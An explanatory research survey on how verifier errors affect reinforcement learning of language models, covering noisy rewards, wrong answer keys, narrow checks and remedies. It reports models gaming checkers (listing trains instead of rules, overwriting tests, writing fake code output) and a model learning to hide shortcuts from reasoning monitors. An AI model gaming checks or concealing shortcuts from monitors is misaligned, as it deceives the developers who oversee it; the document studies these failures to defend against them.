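*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed list of criteria with a learned critic. The policy writes a response, and the critic, a second model, names one thing that is probably wrong with it. An external validator checks only that point. If the validator confirms the fault, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed. Training both models together makes the critic better at finding faults as the policy gets better at avoiding them.

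The reasoning is that a response meets every criterion if and only if it meets the one it is most likely to fail. A perfect critic would always find that criterion, so one check could replace hundreds. In practice the critic is imperfect, and a response can earn full reward because the critic chose a criterion the response meets and missed one it fails.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on eight-sentence biographies, using Wikipedia to check the facts. With an 8-billion-parameter model, 88.9% of the claims were correct, compared with 86.7% for a method that checked every claim. Training needed 76,800 checks instead of 438,949. The biographies contained slightly fewer correct facts on average (24.3 against 25.1) but fewer false ones (3.0 against 3.8). Almost the opposite happened with the rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues studied, where replies gained content and lost accuracy.

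A critic is useful for faults that are hard to list but easy to confirm, such as a wrong date. For medical advice, it could pick out a suspicious dose for a validator to look up in a drug reference. If it flagged a reply as too long or too blunt, the validator would have nothing to look up and would have to be another judge.

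## How much random error in the check can training survive?

Judges, test suites and answer keys all make mistakes, but the policy can exploit only some of them. Among those it can't exploit, a checker may reject one right answer in ten for no consistent reason, or an answer key may list the wrong integer for a competition problem. Gupta and Joshi call an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the attempt is right, not on the question or anything else about the attempt.

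### How much signal is left

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise a checker by one number. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right attempts that the checker accepts, or 1 minus the false-negative rate. Subtracting the false-positive rate (FPR) gives

J = TPR − FPR,

known in statistics as Youden's index. A perfect checker has J = 1, and one that tosses a coin has J = 0. On MATH-500, the rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones has a J of about 0.90. Gupta and Joshi also list a language-model verifier that rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J is about 0.50.

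J determines how strongly GRPO favours correct attempts over incorrect ones. Suppose a fraction s of the policy's attempts are correct and each reward is 0 or 1.

1. A right attempt earns TPR on average, and a wrong one earns FPR.
2. The average reward is q = s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR.
3. The standard deviation of a reward that is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise is σ = √(q(1 − q)).
4. GRPO subtracts q and divides by σ, so the average advantage is (TPR − q)/σ for a right attempt and (FPR − q)/σ for a wrong one.
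5. The gap between them is (TPR − FPR)/σ, or J/σ.

Here are three checkers for a policy that is right half the time:

| | Perfect checker | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| False-positive rate | 0 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| J | 1 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| Spread of rewards, σ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Advantage gap, J/σ | 2.00 | 1.41 | −0.11 |

Checker A still pushes the policy towards right answers, at about 70% of full strength, while checker B pushes it slowly towards wrong ones. B's accuracy would not show this. If only 10% of attempts are right, B gives the correct verdict 61.5% of the time, because it rejects most of the wrong attempts.

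Rad and colleagues turn the gap into a law of motion. In their simplest model, the policy chooses between a right and a wrong answer, and the probability p of the wrong one changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything except J is positive as long as the policy sometimes gives each answer. Wrong answers therefore die out if J is above 0, take over if J is below 0, and neither grow nor shrink on average if J is exactly 0. By their estimate, J = 0.5 means that training takes about twice as many steps, but ends in the same place.

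### Corrupting a test suite on purpose

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems and randomly changed some of the test suite's verdicts. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 updates per run, with eight attempts per problem and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Before training, the model's accuracy on 594 validation problems was about 12.8%.

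| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

Accuracy rose when J was positive, hardly changed when J was 0 and collapsed when J was −0.1. Of the two checkers with J = 0.3, the one that wrongly rejected 70% of correct programs trained a better policy than the one that wrongly accepted 70% of incorrect programs.

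Rad and colleagues relate this difference to how quickly the last wrong answers disappear. But that part of their theory favours a checker with no false negatives, which is the one that did worse. The spread of rewards offers a better explanation. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, the checker with only false negatives gives out few rewards, so σ is 0.19 and the advantage gap is 1.56. The checker with only false positives rewards most attempts, which raises σ to 0.44 and cuts the gap to 0.68. The order reverses once the policy is right more than half the time. False positives should therefore do the most damage on problems that the policy rarely solves. (The formula assumes large groups, so with eight attempts these figures are only approximate.)

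When training stopped, all the runs with positive J were still below the result achieved with a perfect checker. Rad and colleagues expect the noisy runs to catch up eventually, but acknowledge that two passes through the data are too few to show it.

### Flipping every verdict in a group

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied noise that affects a whole group of attempts at once. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short Python problems, with 16 attempts in each group. Each time a problem came up, they reversed every test result for all 16 attempts with probability p. The score is the average share of tests passed on 90 validation problems.

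At noise rates up to p = 20%, the average score late in training was within 1 point of the noise-free run's 89.0. At 30% it was 2.0 points lower. Peak scores fell by 8.3 points at 40% and 30.1 points at 50%. The evidence for tolerance is weaker than the averages suggest, because the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. That interval also covers only variation between training runs and leaves out the uncertainty from having few validation problems.

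Reversing a whole group does limited harm for a simple reason. Every advantage in the group changes sign, so the average advantage is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A.

At p = 30%, the update still points in the right direction on average, but at 40% of its usual strength. At 50%, this signal disappears, although a separate penalty for leaving out the code block still taught the model something about formatting.

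Flipping individual attempts was more harmful than flipping whole groups. Reversing all the test results for 10% of attempts, chosen independently, lowered the peak score by 3.6 points, compared with 0.9 points for flipping 10% of groups. The comparison includes only two runs with individual flips, but there is a plausible mechanism. If all 16 attempts at a problem are wrong, flipping the group gives them all the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from them. Flipping just one gives that wrong attempt an advantage of +3.87, so training reinforces it. At a 10% flip rate, 81% of all-wrong groups would contain at least one flipped attempt.

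Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, had assumed instead that flips within a group would only slow learning, so they flipped the rewards of whole questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics using PPO, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. With rewards flipped for 40% of questions, the model's score on MATH-500 peaked at 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. At 50%, where J is 0, training failed.

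The model started at only 5%, so most of the rise in both runs may have come from learning to present answers properly and use skills it already had. Llama-3.1-8B was much less robust. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when 30% of questions were flipped, although J was then 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts only slower learning.

Real verifiers' errors can harm training more than random errors do. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The score peaked at 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, but with a 4-billion-parameter judge it peaked at 70.4 and then fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results. The run with the smaller judge looks like reward hacking, though the experiment doesn't establish how it happened.

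A J measured before training may also become outdated. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong attempts from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Its J for the stronger model can't exceed 0.17, even if it accepted every correct answer.

### When the answer key is wrong

A wrong answer key causes the same grading error every time the question appears. Suppose the correct answer to a competition problem is 117 but the key lists 171. Every right attempt scores 0, so the true-positive rate for that problem is 0 and its J cannot be positive. If verdicts are instead flipped at random, each problem's J stays positive on average as long as fewer than half of that problem's verdicts are flipped.

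*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of wrong label. An *inactive* label is one that the policy never produces, so every attempt scores 0 and the policy learns nothing from the problem. An *active* label is a wrong answer that the policy sometimes gives, and training reinforces it.

Even inactive labels can reduce accuracy when data is limited. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800 mathematics problems and replaced some answer labels with strings the model was unlikely to write. The model averaged 44.5% on six mathematics benchmarks with 10% of the labels replaced and 36.1% with half replaced.

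The model can still improve on mislabelled problems by learning from correctly labelled ones. In a run with half the labels wrong, its accuracy on both groups rose together at first, then accuracy on the mislabelled problems fell behind. During the early phase, Yang and colleagues replaced a problem's label with the model's most common answer if that answer was stable and becoming more common. This raised the average with half the labels inactive from 36.1% to 44.9%. The method assumes that the model's growing confidence is a sign of correctness, so it could also replace a correct label with a common mistake.

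*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) examined labels that were almost all active. An earlier study had used wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the answer key and found that the same model still improved greatly. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these supposedly wrong labels and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and some labels were correct answers in a different notation.

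They then had GPT-5 Pro find every valid answer to each problem, compared the labels with those answers, and used GPT-5 to catch equivalent answers that the software had missed. A manual check of 100 of GPT-5's decisions found no errors. This removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 that were wrong.

Training on these labels gave much worse results than training on correct ones:

| Benchmark | Loss from training only on wrong labels |
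|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 9.0 points |
| AIME | 10.0 points |
| AMC | 8.5 points |

The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. With several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than before training. Smaller amounts of noise did less damage, with an average loss of 1.5 points when 10% of labels were wrong. The reward curve did not show the damage. Average training reward was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with correct ones, because the wrong labels were answers the model already tended to give.

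Labels chosen at random from the integers 1 to 1,000 did even more harm, leaving the model below its starting accuracy. The distinction between active and inactive labels doesn't fully explain this, since the model should rarely produce any particular random integer. GRPO may have strongly reinforced the rare guesses that happened to match.

Errors in real datasets also did harm. Zhu and Kang took 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into SQL database queries, and corrected errors in 372 of them. Models trained on the corrected version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than models trained on the original. The test set had also been corrected independently, so the gains don't come from the training and test data sharing the same mistakes.

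### Correcting the reward for known errors

If a developer knows a checker's error rates, random errors are easy to correct in principle. The average verdict is FPR for a wrong attempt and FPR + J for a right one. Replacing each verdict r with

(r − FPR) / J

therefore gives an average of 0 for wrong attempts and 1 for right ones. With checker A, acceptance becomes worth 1.14 and rejection −0.29. As J shrinks, the corrected rewards become larger and noisier. The developer has to apply the correction after GRPO has normalised the rewards, because that step would otherwise cancel it.

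Another version of this method corrects only for false negatives. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected answers because of their format, but gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. Zhu and Kang tried it with half the labels wrong and supplied the true noise rates, which don't identify which labels are wrong. Neither it nor four other variants of GRPO brought a consistent improvement.

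### Why the studies disagree

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* and *Noisy Data is Destructive* appear to contradict each other. Gupta and Joshi attribute most of the conflict to the kind of noise. Plesner et al. and Lv et al. flipped verdicts at random, whereas Zhu and Kang used wrong labels that followed the model's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang similarly argue that random flips are a poor model of rule-based checkers, which give the same response the same verdict every time.

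The training budget is another reason the results differ. If noise only slows learning, a noisy run that stops early will finish with lower accuracy than a clean one, but a longer noisy run may catch up. Lv and colleagues compared scores after they had levelled off. Rad and colleagues trained for only two passes through the data, and their noisy runs finished behind.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model can make the loss from random errors permanent. The reward pushes the policy away from that model with a strength proportional to J/σ, and the penalty pulls it back harder the further it has moved. Training settles where the two balance, so a lower J leaves the policy closer to where it started, and more training doesn't help. Gupta and Joshi use this to explain a study in which random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a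 drift penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data. It also left out GRPO's usual cap on changes in token probabilities, and a short test that restored the cap recovered about 6 points.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, show that the kind of noise cannot be the whole explanation. They too replaced correct labels with the model's own wrong answers, using the most frequent one for each problem. With up to 30% of labels wrong, results stayed close to those with clean labels. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong labels in mathematics and science, but performance fell once 50% were wrong for Llama in mathematics and for Qwen on graph puzzles.

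Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model learned before reinforcement learning, particularly whether its written reasoning supports its answers. Llama's training reward rose quickly at every noise level, which suggests it was memorising the labels. After further pretraining on mathematics and fine-tuning on worked reasoning, a small Llama model could learn despite noisy labels. If some of the labels marked as wrong were right, the cause that Zhu and Kang identified could also explain some of the apparent tolerance.

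### Gains from random rewards

Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. This is surprising because a random reward contains no information (J = 0), so it should teach the model nothing. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME problems.

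Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- **Clipping.** The cap on changes in token probabilities can favour what the model already does often, even when the rewards are random. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which helps it solve problems, so strengthening that habit would raise its score.
- **Contamination.** The model may have seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues for this explanation.
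- **Existing ability.** A model that is already good at a task may need little information to improve. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards also helped on some logic tasks that suited the models' abilities, and concluded that this fit matters more than contamination alone.

An experiment by Lv and colleagues supports the idea that training can bring out existing ability without checking answers. They rewarded a Qwen model for using phrases such as "First I need to", whether or not its answer was right. Its accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.2%, close to the 75.9% it reached when rewarded for correct answers. Accuracy later fell because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space for an answer. Like the random-reward results, this result doesn't distinguish reasoning ability from memory of the test problems.

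The three explanations are compatible, and the studies behind them used different prompts, models and forms of clipping, so the dispute remains open. A higher score on an old benchmark therefore doesn't show that a reward contains useful information. Developers can test whether it does by training another copy of the model with random rewards and comparing the two copies on problems published after the model's pretraining.

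Most of the evidence about noise comes from Qwen, the model family at the centre of this dispute. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few trained anything larger than 32 billion parameters. Qwen's tolerance of random flips may therefore not carry over to other models, especially as Llama has repeatedly done worse. Zhu and Kang's SQL experiments included larger models. They used five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters, and all five did better after people corrected the labels.

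## What happens when the check is narrower than the goal?

A check that leaves out part of the goal accepts the same kinds of failure every time, so a policy can raise its reward by producing more of them. Random errors don't create this incentive, because no way of writing an answer makes an error in its favor more likely. Economists studied the problem of incomplete checks in employment contracts long before it appeared in language models.

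### Paying for the part that is easy to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests can measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. A bonus for test scores encourages teachers to work harder, but it also draws their effort away from what the tests don't measure.

Suppose a teacher divides effort between basic skills and higher-order thinking, and the school can measure only basic skills. The wage is a fixed amount plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured skill. If the teacher is indifferent to risk, the best bonus is

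α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

Here B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on thinking. C₁₂ is how much extra effort on one raises the cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of teaching thinking rises as the teacher does more of it. Each extra unit of effort on basic skills displaces C₁₂ / C₂₂ units of effort on thinking. If that ratio is 0.8 and both kinds of effort are worth 1, the best bonus is 0.2. If thinking is worth 1.5 instead, the formula gives −0.2, so the school should not pay a bonus for test scores.

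Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage is best if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task and the worker can move effort freely between tasks. This assumes that people willingly do some work without a bonus. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent of a fixed wage is a constant reward, which leaves the policy unchanged. A narrow reward is therefore worth using only if it produces a better model than the starting one.

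*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the same model to AI. A policy divides limited effort among many qualities, but the evaluation covers only some of them, so the rest get less effort than the designer would want. Wang and Huang expect this to get worse as agents gain tools, because each pair of tools can add a new quality, such as whether the output of one is suitable input for the other. Ten tools make 45 pairs and 100 tools make 4,950. Unless evaluation resources grow as fast as the number of pairs, the share of qualities evaluated shrinks towards zero. That conclusion holds only if each quality needs a separate check, but one end-to-end test can cover many combinations.

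Mahmoud and colleagues trained medical policies with rubrics, and the replies became more complete but less accurate, which fits the multitask model well. The model fits less well when a single skill improves everything, since a policy that learns to reason better may improve on both measured and unmeasured qualities.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues formally defined the problem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). A proxy reward is *hackable* if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the intended reward. If no such pair of policies exists, switching to a policy with a higher proxy score never lowers the intended reward.

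Their main theorem covers any set of policies that contains a continuous region, including the set of all stochastic policies. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the intended reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

Even a check that never accepts a wrong answer can fail this test. Suppose a complete bug fix is worth 1 to the designer and a partial fix 0.5, but the tests give 1 for a complete fix and 0 for anything else:

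| Policy | Intended reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always writes a complete fix | 1 | 1 |
| Always writes a partial fix | 0.5 | 0 |
| Never fixes anything | 0 | 0 |
| Writes a complete fix 10% of the time, otherwise nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The proxy never reverses the designer's ranking of the first three policies, but it scores the fourth higher than the second, while the designer prefers the second. The general proof relies on expected reward being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. Unless both rewards increase in exactly the same direction, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other.

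The theorem still applies when the designer considers only near-optimal policies, or only policies that nearly always take the same action, but not when the designer is restricted to a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that follows a fixed plan for cleaning three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen is safe, because the omission never reverses the ranking of two plans. Rewarding it only for the attic is unsafe, because cleaning the attic alone would rank above cleaning both of the other rooms. Every finite list has some safe but imperfect proxy, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later identified.

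A language model gives some probability to every output, so the theorem applies to it, and almost any practical reward is hackable in this sense. But Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. Under their definition, a reward is hackable if it reverses the ranking of even one pair of possible policies, however small the difference between them and however unlikely training is to reach them.

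### Can the policy reach the loophole?

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added loopholes to a checker to see which ones models would learn to exploit during training. The task was to add and subtract decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for 500 updates, then measured true accuracy on 500 new problems. Before training, the Qwen model scored 20.6% and the OLMo model scored 16.2%.

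| What the checker accepted | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Also half of the wrong answers, chosen at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Also answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Also any response containing a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Also any response containing a certain programming word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

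When the polite word earned reward, the models added it to the start of responses that still contained mostly sound arithmetic. Accuracy levelled off once nearly every response earned full reward, because there was little left to learn from. When the programming word earned reward, the models began to write code they could not run and then make up its output. Training reinforced this method, which gave wrong answers, so accuracy collapsed.

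Egashira and colleagues predict which of these will happen using the *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would earn from a perfect checker. A positive value means that these responses are better than average. The researchers gave OLMo a reward for one of 51 three-word phrases at a time:

- A phrase common in sound working (in 12.1% of responses, conditional advantage +0.27) led to a final accuracy of 68%.
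- A phrase from the instructions (12.8%, −0.13) made the model repeat the prompt instead of answering, and accuracy fell to 2%.
- A phrase that announced a check (5.9%, −0.14) died out before the model could exploit it, and accuracy reached 89%.

A loophole is therefore most dangerous when the policy already triggers it often and the behaviour that comes with it is bad for the task. It does no harm if the policy never triggers it. For example, a Qwen model already trained to follow instructions never wrote the programming word and learned as if the checker were perfect.

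How reliably the loophole earns a reward also matters. When the programming word earned a reward only half the time, the models did not exploit it and training was delayed only slightly. When it earned one 80% of the time, learning was much slower but did not collapse completely. One likely reason is that a correct answer always earns a reward, so doing the arithmetic becomes the better strategy once the model gets enough problems right.

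The initial error rate poorly predicted how much accuracy would suffer. When the checker accepted wrong answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, but not both, the range of wrong answers it accepted was halved. Yet accuracy was lower than when it accepted both, probably because the reward pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Youden's index J, which predicts the effect of random errors, has the same weakness because it doesn't account for which wrong answers the checker accepts.

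Moya and colleagues show theoretically how correctness can fall while reward rises. If the verifier accepts a share p of attempts, and a share q of those are wrong, then the share of correct attempts is p(1 − q). Suppose p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 10% to 30%. Reward goes up, but correct attempts fall from 45% to 42%. This process can also reinforce itself, because wrong answers have more influence on the next update when they make up a larger share of the rewarded attempts.

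### Shortcuts that work on every task

The loopholes in the arithmetic experiments were artificial, but *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes one in an existing logic benchmark. A model sees descriptions of several trains and has to write a rule explaining why some go east and others west, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The checker tests only whether the rule gives each listed train the right direction, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains instead of finding a rule that explains them.

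To detect answers that only listed trains by name, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and tested the same answers again. A real rule still works after this change, but a list of names does not. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, used this shortcut in 74% of the 250 hardest tasks and found a real rule in 3%. The larger GPT-5 found a real rule in half of them and used the shortcut once. GPT-5 mini used the shortcut more often at higher reasoning effort, going from none in 1,000 tasks at low effort to 32 at medium and 83 at high.

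These results suggest that models turn to shortcuts when they rarely succeed without them. Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern in coding, where policies that could alter their own evaluator returned to hacking most readily when legitimate rewards were scarce. But a lack of legitimate success is not enough to cause this, since a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model solved none of the hardest logic tasks and never used the shortcut.

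Training can teach a model to exploit a narrow check. In a controlled experiment, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model in the same way, except that one was rewarded by the original checker and the other by the stricter version with renamed trains. For the model trained with the original checker, scores on the two checkers began to diverge after about 250 updates, and by update 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. The gap stayed near zero for the model trained with the stricter checker.

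### Leaky tests that did little harm

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts of such results. In one, RLVR is robust to false positives and any hacking comes from the base model. In the other, training amplifies hacking.

The best evidence for the first account comes from ordinary programming tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 short Python problems. Some runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and others used a separate set of about 105 per problem. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on new problems the two groups finished 0.20 points apart, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. Results were similar for two other small model families.

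The original tests rewarded programs with real bugs. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that passed them but failed the larger set, and 47.57% were definitely wrong. However, the untrained model already made the same mistakes, and they did not become more common during training.

The type of loophole may explain why the model exploited the logic checker but not these tests. Listing trains works on every logic problem, so each success reinforces the same habit. Wrong programs that pass weak tests tend to fail in different ways on different problems, and a mistake that earns reward on one problem helps little on the next. Zhang's main runs lasted 400 updates, and rewarded mistakes did not increase in a continuation to 800. But the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models, or models trained for much longer, could still find a more general trick.

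A policy can also learn a trick before reinforcement learning begins. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models could overwrite the tests that scored them. Of six models fine-tuned on examples that included 1.2% hacking, two began to hack within 100 updates, and their true performance collapsed. Of eight models that hadn't seen those examples, two learned to hack, but their true performance only levelled off. There were too few models to show that the examples made hacking more common, but hacking did more damage in the models that had seen them.

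### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainer

Tests for a code change in a real repository can miss errors in what the code does and ignore other qualities that maintainers care about. The audit of SWE-bench cited by Gupta and Joshi concerns the first problem. Its attacker got wrong patches past the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks. A single attempt was enough on 18.4%. On R2E-Gym, another collection of repository tasks, repeated attempts succeeded on at least 25.0%. The audit also examined 134 public sets of model results and found inflated pass rates on the vulnerable tasks.

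METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the second problem in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source repositories. It passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them, but none of its patches was ready to merge. Common faults included too few new tests, missing documentation and poor formatting. In a follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers reviewed patches from several models. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the benchmark's tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions.

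The multitask model would predict these faults from a reward based only on tests, since documentation and readable code earn no reward. But neither METR study trained a model, so they cannot show that test-based rewards caused the faults. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies that measured verifier error in long agentic tasks like these.

### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

Formal proof does not entirely remove the gap. A program such as Lean checks every step, so a proof it accepts establishes the formal statement. But somebody still has to translate the original problem into that statement, and Lean cannot check whether the translation is faithful.

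A small mistake in a formal statement can change the problem. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A statement that uses natural numbers where the original problem meant integers may therefore be a different theorem. If a statement's assumptions contradict each other, such as by requiring a number to be both greater than 3 and less than 2, any conclusion follows and the proof is trivial.

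Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of Lean problems that reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some faults inflated scores by making problems trivial, while others lowered scores by making problems impossible to prove. Automatic translation adds its own errors. One system translates a model's answers into Lean and then tries to prove them, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct.

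The remaining work is still much less than checking a proof by hand. A reviewer has to read the statement and its definitions, which may fill a page, but can leave a proof of thousands of lines to Lean. In reinforcement learning, a reward from Lean can therefore be no better than the statements in the training set, and a policy will also be rewarded for proving trivial ones.

### Penalising what the model admits

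Developers can widen a check by looking at the model's written reasoning as well as its answer, and penalising any sign of a shortcut. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., OpenAI, 2025) found that such a penalty can teach a model to hide its reward hacking instead of giving it up. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) showed the same risk in a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

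The penalty was meant to reduce shortcuts, but it was based on what the model wrote about them. The model could lower the penalty by solving the task properly or by taking the shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning. Google gave this case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and Baker and colleagues advise against strong training pressure on that reasoning. Such pressure also makes the reasoning less useful to people checking a reward for loopholes.

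### Closing the gap

Developers can look for loopholes before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes *fuzzing* the verifier, or feeding it many unusual outputs to find wrong ones that it accepts. Zhang's audit needed only 16 attempts per problem from the untrained model, and its results predicted well which tests would later reward wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80). According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the wrongly given reward. Such audits find mistakes that the current model makes or that the tester thinks of, so they can miss a trick that appears only after long training.

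Some loopholes have a precise fix, like renaming the trains. Gupta and Joshi also report that better-protected graders for tool-using agents cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts without reducing task success. Fixes like these work only for the loopholes they target.

A language model can judge whether a response does what the user intended, as well as whether it passes the formal check. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that this takes extra memory and computation throughout training. The judge also has loopholes. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, researchers retrained a judge to reject outputs that had previously fooled it. This prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused, but a new search found outputs that still fooled the retrained judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

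If a reliable check exists but is expensive, a developer can use it occasionally. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker for one update in ten and the faulty one for the rest. This restored most of the accuracy lost to loopholes that had made training level off. With the programming-word loophole, the model still collapsed unless they used the perfect checker for every second update. Even then, the models usually kept triggering the loophole but learned to combine it with correct answers.

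Some independent check of this kind is necessary. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. The record would look the same if the accepted errors and the correct answers swapped places, so any rule that suppresses the errors in one case would suppress the correct answers in the other. The result also applies to penalties for drifting from the starting model, because they add no new information about correctness.

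One remedy is to audit a sample of accepted answers and use the verdicts to correct each update. In a language-model experiment, reward was rising while correctness fell, and this correction reversed the decline in correctness. The method requires an auditor who can tell which accepted answers are wrong. That is easy for arithmetic, but auditing medical advice may take a physician's time, and auditors may disagree just as other judges do.

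Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest redesigning jobs instead, so that one worker does the easily measured tasks with strong incentives and another does the rest for a fixed wage. A developer could similarly use strong rewards only on tasks where the check covers nearly the whole goal. The analogy is imperfect because a single policy does all the tasks, and a habit learned on one can spread to others.

The evidence for most of these remedies is limited. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. No method in their survey has been shown to handle all three kinds of error at once: random errors, exploitable errors, and consistent errors that the policy cannot exploit.

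## What if results come late or an attempt cannot be repeated?

Even a check that covers the whole goal is of little use if the result takes months to arrive or the policy gets only one attempt. In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, named three conditions for letting a model practise a task. The task must be *resettable*, so that a new attempt can start, *efficient*, so that the model can make many attempts, and *rewardable*, so that an automatic process can score each one. Wei's list does not include the first condition.

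The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) that being able to run many attempts in parallel, each in an identical copy of the environment, matters as much as being able to check the result. A thousand agents can each add a feature to their own copy of a repository. They can't all practise buying something on Amazon, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through, because the company would detect and block the bots.

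Patel offers this as an underrated reason why AI had improved more slowly at *computer use* (operating software through its screen) than at coding and mathematics. The essay also mentions two alternative explanations, that models see far less high-quality visual data than text in pretraining and that an hour of video fills about a million tokens of context.

### Is computer use still behind?

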